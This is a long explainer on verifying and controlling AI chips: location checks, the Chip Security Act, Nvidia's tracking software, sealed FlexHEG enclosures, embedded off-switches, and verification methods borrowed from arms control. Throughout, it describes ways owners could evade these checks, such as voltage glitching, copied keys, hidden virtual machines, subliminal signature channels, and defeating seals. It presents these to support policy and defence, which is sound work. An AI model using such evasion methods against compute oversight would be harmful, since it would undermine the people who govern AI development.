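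IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says the method is much less precise than satellite positioning but precise enough for export controls, where officials mainly want to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the method doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing, which benefits owners. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

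The distance limit applies to whatever device holds the signing key, so it fails if the owner copies the key to a second chip, as O'Gara and colleagues warn.

Location checks therefore work better against an owner who lies about a chip's location than against one who stops responding. Without the key, an owner cannot make a chip appear closer than it is, but can unplug the network cable to prevent any reply. A missing reply can still help investigators. Inspectors saw the 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre and had no reason to return. With daily checks, the replies would have stopped or slowed soon after the smuggler packed the servers, and officials would have had an address to visit. The chips would still have worked in China, though, because a location check alone does not disable a chip that fails it or stops replying.

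In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published the most careful assessment so far, *Tracking AI Chips*. The researchers compared on-site, postal and video inspections with inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, asking whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and reply-time checks met all four criteria. One of the researchers told Tavenner that they simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than reply-time checks.

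CSET recommends using reply-time checks to find suspicious cases and inspections to follow them up. It would make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and have a certified third party run the servers. CSET is lukewarm about location checks overall. It expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to "significant shortcomings". It also expects the checks to come at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", which seems hard to reconcile with IAPS's figure.

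The method suits the modest goal of producing leads. As the researcher told Tavenner, export enforcement can succeed by breaking up some large smuggling rings, without stopping every shipment. A treaty partner worried about one secret training run would need much more than leads.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

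The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provision, which gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether somebody has diverted a chip. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Commerce could therefore satisfy the law without any reply-time checks. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An owner could then prepare for them, as the smuggler with 2,400 chips did.

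The bill does not cover operating licences. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that would hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause addresses objections to remote control of chips and limits the law to detecting diversion.

The chip industry opposed the bill anyway. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his comments from an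 interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

Foster is an interested party, but the demonstrations on H100s make the account easy to believe. It doesn't show, though, that a company able to add a location check to its chips could make one that withstands a determined owner. Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

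By July 2026 the Chip Security Act had become part of the negotiations over the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported on the move to add it to the bill along with two other export measures aimed at China. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chip-making equipment.

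On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators had needed only Scott's approval and expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures would probably become law if the bill included them. As of 5 December the Chip Security Act was not law, and a year earlier Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar export measure from the defence bill.

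### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States must use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records feed audits by the Commerce Department.

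Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began in 2025 as a free service for customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes an open-source program that shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors their health and checks their integrity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the program estimates location from server readings and communication delays. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

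This mechanism depends on the owner's cooperation more than any other here. The customer runs the software on servers it controls, and neither Stanciuc nor Martin reports anything that would stop a GPU from working if its owner removed the software. Nvidia's leverage is commercial, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

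That is a real incentive for a company that wants next year's chips, but not for a shell company that will have dissolved by then. It may also make companies that don't report easier to notice. Nvidia can compare a customer's reports with its own sales records only if it knows what the customer bought, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, according to Tavenner's interview.

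### What still needs hardening

Petrie shares CNAS's reservation about well-resourced attackers with physical access, and concedes that firmware licensing remains vulnerable to them unless the hardware changes. But such attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, so Petrie worries most about attacks that scale cheaply. Theft of the regulator's signing key would be the worst, because the thief could issue valid licences for every chip at once. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence would make that harder.

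CNAS would introduce the mechanisms in stages. Exported chips would first get a firmware licence linked to the terms of their export permit, as an extra precaution for sales the government already intended to allow to places with a high risk of diversion. Next would come tamper-evident chips, backed by occasional inspections. Later generations would get stronger physical protection, which CNAS calls working towards "tamper-proofing", to reduce the work left to inspectors. The proposed design centres on a hardened security module that prevents the chip from running without current firmware and, where required, a current licence.

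Under the CNAS plan, a vendor could get government permission to sell to riskier destinations as its chips gained security features, and the government would pay outside researchers to look for flaws. The prospect of these sales is supposed to persuade vendors to fund most of the engineering.

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of serious work. A firm that had started at once could have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028. Most of that time would go into making chips resist physical tampering or show signs of it. Firmware can add a licence check to a GPU already in a data centre, but it cannot add a sensor or a sealed casing, so chips sold before these physical protections are ready will lack them for as long as they run.

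## The view that chips need new hardware designed against their owners

An owner who wants to break the rules can simply leave an H100's confidential mode switched off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives this as a reason why trusted execution environments (TEEs) are not enough. Attestation makes it harder to falsify a record of what ran inside a TEE, but the owner can still run other software that has no rules built in. So although a TEE can support claims about past work, it can't enforce a promise about future work.

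Signed firmware does restrict the owner, but the restriction depends on a few checks in a chip that was not designed to withstand laboratory attacks. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is a well-timed disturbance of the chip's voltage, which can make the signature check pass when it should fail. Defences exist, such as repeating the check, but if the check is in read-only code, they can't be added until the next chip.

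Designers who expect the owner to cooperate leave out parts that are needed only when the owner doesn't. Nobody pays for a tamper sensor in the casing, or a battery to keep it running when the server is unplugged, to protect a GPU from the company that bought it. A vendor cannot add those parts through an update. An update also cannot make it possible for a suspicious foreign government to inspect a proprietary chip with 80 billion transistors for backdoors.

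The people who hold this view still see uses for existing features. Petrie designed the firmware licence in the previous section, and Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report. They would use TEE-backed software for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack its chips, and as a stopgap between states until better hardware exists. But Petrie and Aarne's appendix lists seven technical options, and TEEs are only the first. The others include reusing the GPU's own security processor, replacing the network card, modifying the HBM and adding a small separate chip beside the GPU.

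### A sealed box with its own processor

The idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, came from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set the requirement that even highly sophisticated physical tampering should not get around the chip's checks without permanently disabling the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a fuller version, which the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

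The design puts a GPU and all its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the GPU passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. Nobody then has to trust the GPU, and only the guarantee processor needs a published design that all sides can audit. They could compare random samples of the finished guarantee processors with that design.

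Suppose a government has promised a treaty partner not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and its laboratory has 2,000 of these boxes. Before work starts, the laboratory declares which boxes will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the declared boxes or requests approval for them from an outside body. It then creates a session key and sends it only to those boxes, so any other chip would receive ciphertext. The guarantee processors can now identify which GPUs are working together. Nobody could learn this from one GPU alone, because a GPU multiplying matrices in a forbidden training run looks much like one doing so in a permitted run.

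During the run, the laboratory's software declares how each operation will change the GPU's memory. The guarantee processor reads some of that memory and recomputes a sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would give it about as much computing power as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU, or half a percent of the GPU's total. The guarantee processors add up the operations across all 2,000 boxes and sign a statement that the total stayed below 10²⁴. The treaty partner learns neither the exact total nor anything about the model.

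If the parties want, the same hardware can enforce a rule by stopping a run that would exceed the limit. They would also decide who can change the rule, for example any four of six governments. To prevent owners from continuing to use an old version, the guarantee processor could block the GPU unless it receives a firmware update about every three months.

The sampling step is the least developed. Petrie and Aarne don't yet know how hard it would be for an owner to feed the guarantee processor false memory readings while running something else, and they leave that question to the project that would build the hardware.

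### What happens when someone opens the box

The enclosure has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls. Drilling or cutting the wall changes the mesh's electrical properties, which triggers a detection circuit. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps them running when the owner cuts the power. If they detect an intrusion, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements about itself. An owner who gets inside should find a GPU that still works but can no longer sign those statements.

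That is enough for verification, but a working GPU would still satisfy an owner who no longer cares about verification, so the response can also destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this: capacitors that release a damaging surge, thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches (antifuses), and nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to wreck the circuits. Capacitors would be the easiest to add to existing designs, while antifuses have to be part of the chip from the start.

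A device with a self-destruct mechanism also worries its owner. A hostile state might try to trigger it remotely across an entire country, or hide a flaw in the guarantee processor that quietly corrupts computations, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose separating the tamper response completely from the guarantee processor, so that no message could set it off. In a February 2025 talk, davidad also said that FlexHEG must not provide a covert channel for watching the owner.

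A simpler enclosure would have no battery. Its mesh would act as a physically unclonable function, a structure whose random manufacturing variations yield a secret key when measured. Damaging the mesh would destroy the key. But deriving a key can take seconds, while an active sensor responds in milliseconds. And if the key unlocks firmware that the GPU needs, one leaked copy of that firmware could let owners run every chip without its key.

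### Who the box has to keep out

Petrie and Aarne analyse four uses in an appendix on threat models. The enclosure has a different job in each.

| Use | Attacker | What the enclosure has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic oversight | A company acting secretly, through a few trusted employees | Show tampering to an inspector |
| Verifying a treaty | A state acting secretly, perhaps with hundreds of specialists | Show tampering, even on a small share of chips |
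| Enforcing a treaty | A state acting openly | Disable the chip before the attacker gets control |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Outside thieves or rogue employees | Erase secrets on every device, since one breach may be enough |

The number of chips an attacker needs to compromise varies as widely as attackers' resources. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to open only one box, while a state that wants to escape licensing has to free thousands or millions of chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask only that circumvention cost more than it is worth to most actors. The precedent they cite, the Biological Weapons Convention, is a poor one. They say it made cheating harder through surprise inspections, but the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

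The third use is the hardest and most needs new hardware. No product is yet known to meet its requirements. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, all from IBM and a company called Private Machines. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes one of them, the ENFORCER SRX1, as a server that keeps intruders out "even with physical access". Nobody has publicly broken the current devices, though researchers broke an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think state attackers could probably get through the best enclosures available, and they can't estimate how much it would cost to open each additional device.

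### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Those products protect far less demanding hardware than a GPU rack. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an enclosure has to let the heat out without weakening its wall. The wall could run between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall encloses the cooler too, air or liquid has to cross it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, with radio sensors to detect changes in its shape. A liquid-cooled box could keep its own coolant in a closed loop and pass the heat to a second loop at the wall. Both designs are only sketches, and no test of either on a GPU has been published.

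Repairs may be the harder problem, because technicians who can open the box can also tamper with it. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, which Petrie and Aarne use as an example, had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones, so there were at most about 360 such faults, or 0.15 per GPU per year. At that rate, a box containing one GPU would have a fault every six or seven years, which is longer than its likely service life, but a sealed rack of 72 would have about 11 a year. These rates are upper limits, because some of the faults would have been in cables or other parts outside the box, and a restart clears some without a repair. Even so, a rack could not stay sealed for three years unless it could keep working after some parts failed.

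Petrie and Aarne propose putting spare GPUs inside the enclosure, just as solid-state drives contain spare memory. This would work better in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one dead chip disrupts the routes around it. But spares are expensive, since four would add nearly 6 percent to the number of GPUs in a rack of 72. They guess that developers would accept costs rising by 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation and 20 percent with strong political backing.

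Larger boxes around the GPUs can follow standard rack dimensions, but they give an attacker more wall to search for a weak point and more GPUs if one attack succeeds. Smaller boxes mostly avoid these problems but take longer to design, because they have to fit closely around a particular chip.

False alarms do more damage here than a licence that fails to renew, because the owner may not get the chip back. If 100,000 chips were in separate boxes and each box raised a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, which would take an excellent sensor, the owner would still lose 100 chips a year, or about two a week. At one false alarm per box in 100 years, the owner would lose nearly three chips a day. Putting 72 chips in each box would not change the average loss if the rate per box stayed the same, but each false alarm would ruin 72 chips at once.

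False alarms also weaken security. If 100 boxes a year destroy themselves for no reason, an owner who ruins 20 more while practising an attack can blame the sensors.

The 2024 memo's protection against power cuts makes false alarms worse. In one version, the circuit that keeps the nanothermite from igniting needs power, so the chip destroys itself when the power runs out. An owner then gains nothing by cutting power to the sensors, but a flat battery would destroy an honest owner's GPU. The memo suggests that chips might need power throughout shipment, like refrigerated cargo.

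### Sending all the traffic through one processor

Ansari raises a different objection, which is that nobody has established how much performance a GPU would lose if all its input and output passed through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne give a rough estimate for encryption, which is part of that work, assuming about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with other GPUs over NVLink, so encrypting all of that traffic would take 6.75 × 10¹³ operations a second, or about 3 percent of the chip's capacity. Encrypting the slower PCIe traffic would take about 0.5 percent, and encrypting everything that moves to and from HBM about 11 percent. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption more efficiently.

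That estimate covers the amount of work, but the objection is at least as much about delay. In the Blackwell benchmark described earlier, short writes between GPUs took almost four times as long even though dedicated circuits did the encryption. A guarantee processor would have to inspect traffic as well as encrypt it, so Ansari's question remains open for the full design.

Petrie and Aarne partly avoid the problem by starting with the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Network cards already encrypt traffic at up to 100 billion bytes a second, and a third party could make a replacement without redesigning the GPU. Amazon uses its own cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

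But the network card is a worse place to monitor the GPUs from. The 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card. The card could read the GPUs' memory directly, but the readings would pass through other components, where a sophisticated owner might falsify them. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode also blocked other companies' devices from taking such readings. The version that is easiest to retrofit therefore loses much of what made the full design convincing, which was that nothing could reach the GPU by another route.

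### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

The second design, in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the GPU, so there is no central processor to attack. Each block runs its own licence check and stops a small part of the chip's work if the check fails.

Each block uses the random-request form of licence described earlier. The block's allowance is zero at power-on and rises only when the regulator has signed its latest random number. Every operation uses up a little of the allowance, and when none is left, the block stops doing its part of the work. That part can be simple, such as sending a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. The chip fails closed because a GPU that misroutes its data produces useless output.

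In the main version, the blocks hold no secrets. Each checks licences using only the regulator's public key, which is fixed in its wiring, so an owner who photographs every transistor learns nothing that would help forge a licence. This removes a weakness shared by confidential computing and FlexHEG, where all security depends on a signing key inside a device that the owner holds.

The blocks are small. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four to a gate, and Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks,

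*10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors,*

which is 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that a block would need extra circuits to detect disturbances, keep its timing constant and mask its calculations with random values. Every block would need to detect disturbances, but constant timing and masking mainly stop secrets from leaking, so they matter much less for a block that stores none. Petrie also proposes adding some blocks that store secret keys, in case someone breaks the public-key method, and Ansari's objection applies fully to those.

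But transistor counts seem unlikely to make the design impractical. Even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, 1,000 blocks would fit in 0.5 percent of the chip, and 10,000 would take 5 percent. It could be harder to fit the blocks among a GPU's fastest circuits without slowing those circuits, and Petrie concedes that the blocks might complicate the chip's layout.

A chip would also have to send out random numbers for each round of licences, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes. At 16 bytes per block, that covers only about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. This is little data for an ordinary network, but an owner whose data centre has no outside connection may object to exporting random-looking numbers that could conceal other information.

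### One strong boundary or many weak ones

Petrie argues that the off-switch reverses the usual disadvantage of defenders, who have to stop every attack while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Here the attacker has to disable most of the blocks without harming the circuits beside them. An attacker who could disable any one block cleanly with 99.9 percent reliability would disable all 10,000 cleanly on about one chip in 22,000.

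That calculation overstates the protection in two ways. First, an owner may not need the entire chip. Manufacturers routinely sell processors with defective sections switched off, so an owner might settle for freeing part of a GPU, if that part could still communicate. Second, the calculation treats each block as a separate obstacle, but identical blocks share any flaw in their design. Someone who steals the regulator's key or finds a route that no block guards defeats all of them at once. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, having auditors check the chip's layout for unguarded routes, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

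| | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it can govern | What a chip computes, and with which other chips | Whether a chip runs |
| Secret inside the device | A signing key | None in the main version |
| What a physical attacker has to do | Enter one enclosure without setting off its sensors | Disable most blocks without damaging their neighbours |
| What could defeat every chip at once | A flaw in the guarantee processor, or stolen update keys | An unguarded route through the chip, or stolen licence keys |
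| Chips already sold | Could be retrofitted, with weaker protection | Cannot be changed |

Ansari thinks an enclosure is easier to harden than the blocks, which lie exposed across the chip, because all the defensive effort can go into one perimeter. But that perimeter is then a single point of failure. Ansari prefers the enclosed processor for international verification. That seems right if a treaty limits particular kinds of training, because a licensed chip with off-switches can train anything until its allowance runs out. If the aim is only to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, the off-switch is simpler and doesn't depend on keeping a secret from the chip's owner. The two could also be combined, and Petrie lists enclosures among the extra protections for chips with off-switches.

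Petrie's main imagined attacker is a secret private project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which gives it up to $100,000 for each. Petrie treats a state attacking openly as the "ambitious" case. Petrie expects the chips' tiny features to help protect them, because the most common circuit-editing tools can't resolve features that small. A LessWrong comment by jonathan h, who has recruited for TamperSec, a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware, disputes this, arguing that editing tools have not reached their physical limit on an H100. The comment gives the wrong manufacturing process for the H100 and takes the chip's feature size from a chatbot, so it doesn't settle the matter. But a chip will be in use for years, so the limited resolution of today's tools is a weak basis for its defence.

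### What anyone has built

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes of the entire system by the end of 2025. The builders report more modest progress. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which are hard to falsify without physical changes. The PL Network directory lists a team designing open, tamper-proof computing hardware. The team has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and raised philanthropic seed money, but gives no test results. TamperSec's hiring post, also by jonathan h, sought engineers to design and prototype tamper-detection parts.

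None of these is a GPU inside a finished enclosure with a working guarantee processor. In April 2026, Ansari still classed both FlexHEG and embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million project to produce a first version. Their estimates for its parts total 40 to 90 person-years, most of it for the guarantee processor and for recording and checking what the GPUs compute. If the result fitted easily into existing data centres, deployment could follow in two to four years. But its enclosure would only be tamper-evident. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a separate project might develop an enclosure that could defeat a state acting openly, and that governments with classified knowledge are better placed to judge whether this is feasible. The first version would therefore lack the protection that most clearly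 requires new hardware.

Building the protections into the GPU itself would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add them to all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. If the vendors had started in December 2026, the changeover would finish between 2030 and 2034. Every chip sold in the meantime adds to the number that would need replacing or retrofitting, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* predicts that this problem will grow with each year of production.

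## The view that checks must not depend only on a chip the owner holds

Even if vendors started now, chips built to withstand attacks by their owners would not replace today's chips before the 2030s, and a verifier would still have to trust whoever made them. Some researchers would therefore treat a chip's report as one piece of evidence among several, and gather the rest with equipment and inspectors that the owner does not control. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the fullest account of this approach. They judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. In reaching this conclusion, they assume that states can train large models across many small sites and that a treaty may have to cover militaries and intelligence agencies.

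### Sensors on a rival's soil

The closest precedent comes from nuclear arms control. According to *On the limits of steganography*, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report some facts, such as the number of missiles, and conceal others, such as their location. A ban on nuclear tests raised the same problem, because small or muffled underground explosions are hard to detect from abroad and each side would have needed seismometers on land the other controlled.

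Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote a series of papers on Sandia's solution. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he assumed that the sensor's host and the monitor who wanted its data would both cheat if they could.

The monitor needed proof that the readings came from its sensor and had not been altered. Encrypting them would have worried the host, which could not have checked what else the station was sending. The station instead sent readable data with an authentication tag, a short code computed from the data and a secret key. The host could read everything but could not change a reading without making its tag invalid.

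Authentication tags checked with a secret key left the host exposed, because anyone who could check a tag could also make one. The United States could have forged data showing a Soviet explosion. Simmons's solution joined two or more authentication channels, so that each party had to trust only the part it had supplied. Nobody could then forge data undetected unless every party colluded, and an outside arbiter could rely on the record. Another Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key methods for monitoring by many countries at once. The station signs the data with a private key, and anybody can check the signature without being able to produce one.

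Signatures gave the host a new worry because they can smuggle information out. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons showed that a tag of *r* bits can carry *l* hidden bits if the sender accepts only *r − l* bits of protection against forgery. If a 20-bit tag carried 10 hidden bits, a random forgery would pass about once in a thousand tries instead of once in a million. The host might have no practical way to detect the hidden message. The random numbers that embedded off-switches would send to a regulator raise the same concern.

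All these measures protected the data only after the sensor had produced it. Simmons assumed that the sensor system itself worked, and that cheating would consist of forging, altering or replaying its data. A valid signature shows which key signed a reading, but someone could still have moved the sensor, fed it a false signal or copied the key.

Engineers had to guard against those risks physically. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes a station with its authentication circuits down a borehole, beside the seismometers. The circuits destroyed their keys if anyone tried to raise the assembly. They also changed keys periodically, and a radiation shield guarded against probing. The station used 150 watts, so two propane tanks could run it for about a year without the host's electricity. A single B200 GPU draws up to eight times as much power,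 and its signing key is in a rack the owner can open.

Today's test-ban monitoring also uses evidence from outside the country being monitored. According to Physics Today's *A new era of nuclear test verification*, the planned network has 337 facilities, most of them maintained by their host countries. The stations authenticate their data at source, but *Putting the CTBT into practice* describes the overlap in their coverage as a further protection. A country that doctored its own station's readings could still be exposed by recordings from neighbouring countries. A training run produces no tremor that stations abroad could detect, so a verifier has to collect most of its extra evidence at the site.

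Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States installed an inspection portal in the Soviet Union to count the missiles leaving a factory. A portal in a guarded perimeter gives some assurance that the count is complete, because a missile has no other way out. The nearest equivalents at a data centre are its network cables and power lines, but a computation can finish without anything large passing through either.

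### How well seals work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons, uses seals and cameras between inspections. Verifiers of AI sites could do the same with racks of GPUs. The benefit would depend on how often someone could open a seal and then restore or replace it without visible signs of tampering.

Roger Johnston and a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing tamper-indicating seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that quick, low-tech methods defeated all 79 seals examined. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reports the defeat of all 94 seals it covers, including electronic ones. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covers 198. By 2006 the team had data on 244 designs, about a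 fifth of which played some role in nuclear safeguards. The median attack took 43 seconds, not counting the time spent devising it, and required $5 worth of tools and supplies. Expensive seals were barely better than cheap ones.

After those results, nobody should rely on an ordinary seal alone to protect a rack that sits in the owner's own building for months. The results matter less for a programme that combines seals with other checks, as Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out when it publicised the research. The 79-seal study also suggested that minor, cheap changes could greatly improve many seal designs.

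Cameras show why the combination helps. In the 1980s the IAEA had more than 200 film-camera systems, each taking a picture about every 20 minutes for three months. A picture would have captured a 43-second attack on a seal at a random moment less than 4 percent of the time. But an owner who opens a rack to attack a GPU usually has to take it to a laboratory. If the GPU were gone for a day, 72 pictures would show the gap, unless the owner put a convincing dummy in its place.

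In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) argue that conventional seals are weak because they must store evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives an attacker time to remove it. They propose an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts with secret information and erases it when someone opens the seal. To hide the opening, the attacker would have to restore information they never knew. Sandia's borehole circuits used this principle, as would the sealed enclosures proposed for GPUs.

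### Checking the work of 10,000 GPUs

Gloria Z describes a simple way to cheat in the 10,000-GPU data centre from earlier. The company runs approved software in a protected virtual machine and gives the verifier its attestation report. The company then uses its hypervisor to start a second protected virtual machine, which runs a different model without monitoring. The report on the first machine is accurate but contains no sign of the second.

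The checks in the table come from Gloria Z, Harack and colleagues, and Ansari. Each provides evidence that such a report leaves out.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected and sealed racks | Extra GPUs or altered wiring | A skilled attack on the seals |
| Power meters | GPUs that are busy when the owner says they are idle or broken | A hidden job that is small beside the normal load |
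| Network meters | Undeclared jobs that exchange data between racks | Work inside one rack, or work that rarely communicates |
| Memory challenges | A GPU that isn't holding the model it is supposed to be running | Work done between challenges |
| Recomputation | False log entries, or jobs that needed less computing than the owner claimed | Work that the owner never declared |
| Satellite and infrared images | Undeclared data centres | What the computers inside are doing |

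Power meters could help show why the 300 GPUs in the earlier example stopped reporting for a week. If they were B200s, they would draw up to 360 kilowatts at full load. That demand would disappear if the GPUs had really broken down, but most of it would remain if they were being used for a secret training run.

A smaller fraud would be much harder to detect. The 10,000 GPUs would draw up to 12 megawatts, so hiding 1 percent of them would mean hiding about 120 kilowatts. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts. That run took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, more than half of MIRI's proposed limit. Ordinary changes in users' demand over a day could easily hide a load of that size.

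Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95 percent accuracy by combining power readings with network traffic and server measurements, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. Even without disguise, if one job in 1,000 were a forbidden training run and the classifier misjudged 5 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every forbidden run it caught.

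Network traffic reveals cooperation between GPUs, since training and answering users' questions produce different patterns. However, a meter on the data centre's network misses NVLink traffic inside a rack. Developers have also learned to train with much less communication. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained across distant sites that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

In a memory challenge, a verifier has a GPU do a quick calculation with a model's weights. An H100 can read 70 gigabytes of weights from its own memory in about 0.02 seconds, but it takes more than a second to fetch them from the server over PCIe. If the calculation used all the weights, this delay would expose a GPU that held another model in place of the approved one. The verifier would have to issue these challenges often and without warning.

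Recomputation checks the content of the log. Suppose the company says one server spent Tuesday answering users with an approved model. As the server worked, the system recorded a cryptographic commitment to the model, the questions and the answers. A commitment is a short code that binds the company to the data without revealing it, so the company cannot substitute other data later.

The verifier picks an hour at random. The company sends the original data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment, run the model on the same questions and compare the answers. The verifier can also supply its own secret tests, for instance to check that the treaty allows the model, and only the results leave the data centre.

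A stolen attestation key is much less useful against this check. The owner could sign a false log entry, but the entry would fail unless the model had produced the logged answers to the logged questions. To pass the check, the owner would usually have to do the declared work, which takes up the computing time it was trying to free.

Recomputation also shows how long the work should take. If the company declared 24 hours of work and the neutral data centre could do it on identical hardware in 21.6 hours, the company would have to explain the other 10 percent of the declared time.

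Harack and colleagues propose two ways to produce the commitments. One uses the confidential computing features of existing chips, and the other uses new network hardware that records commitments to all traffic passing through it. A treaty could require both. To cheat, an owner would then have to defeat two systems with different roots of trust and keep their records consistent.

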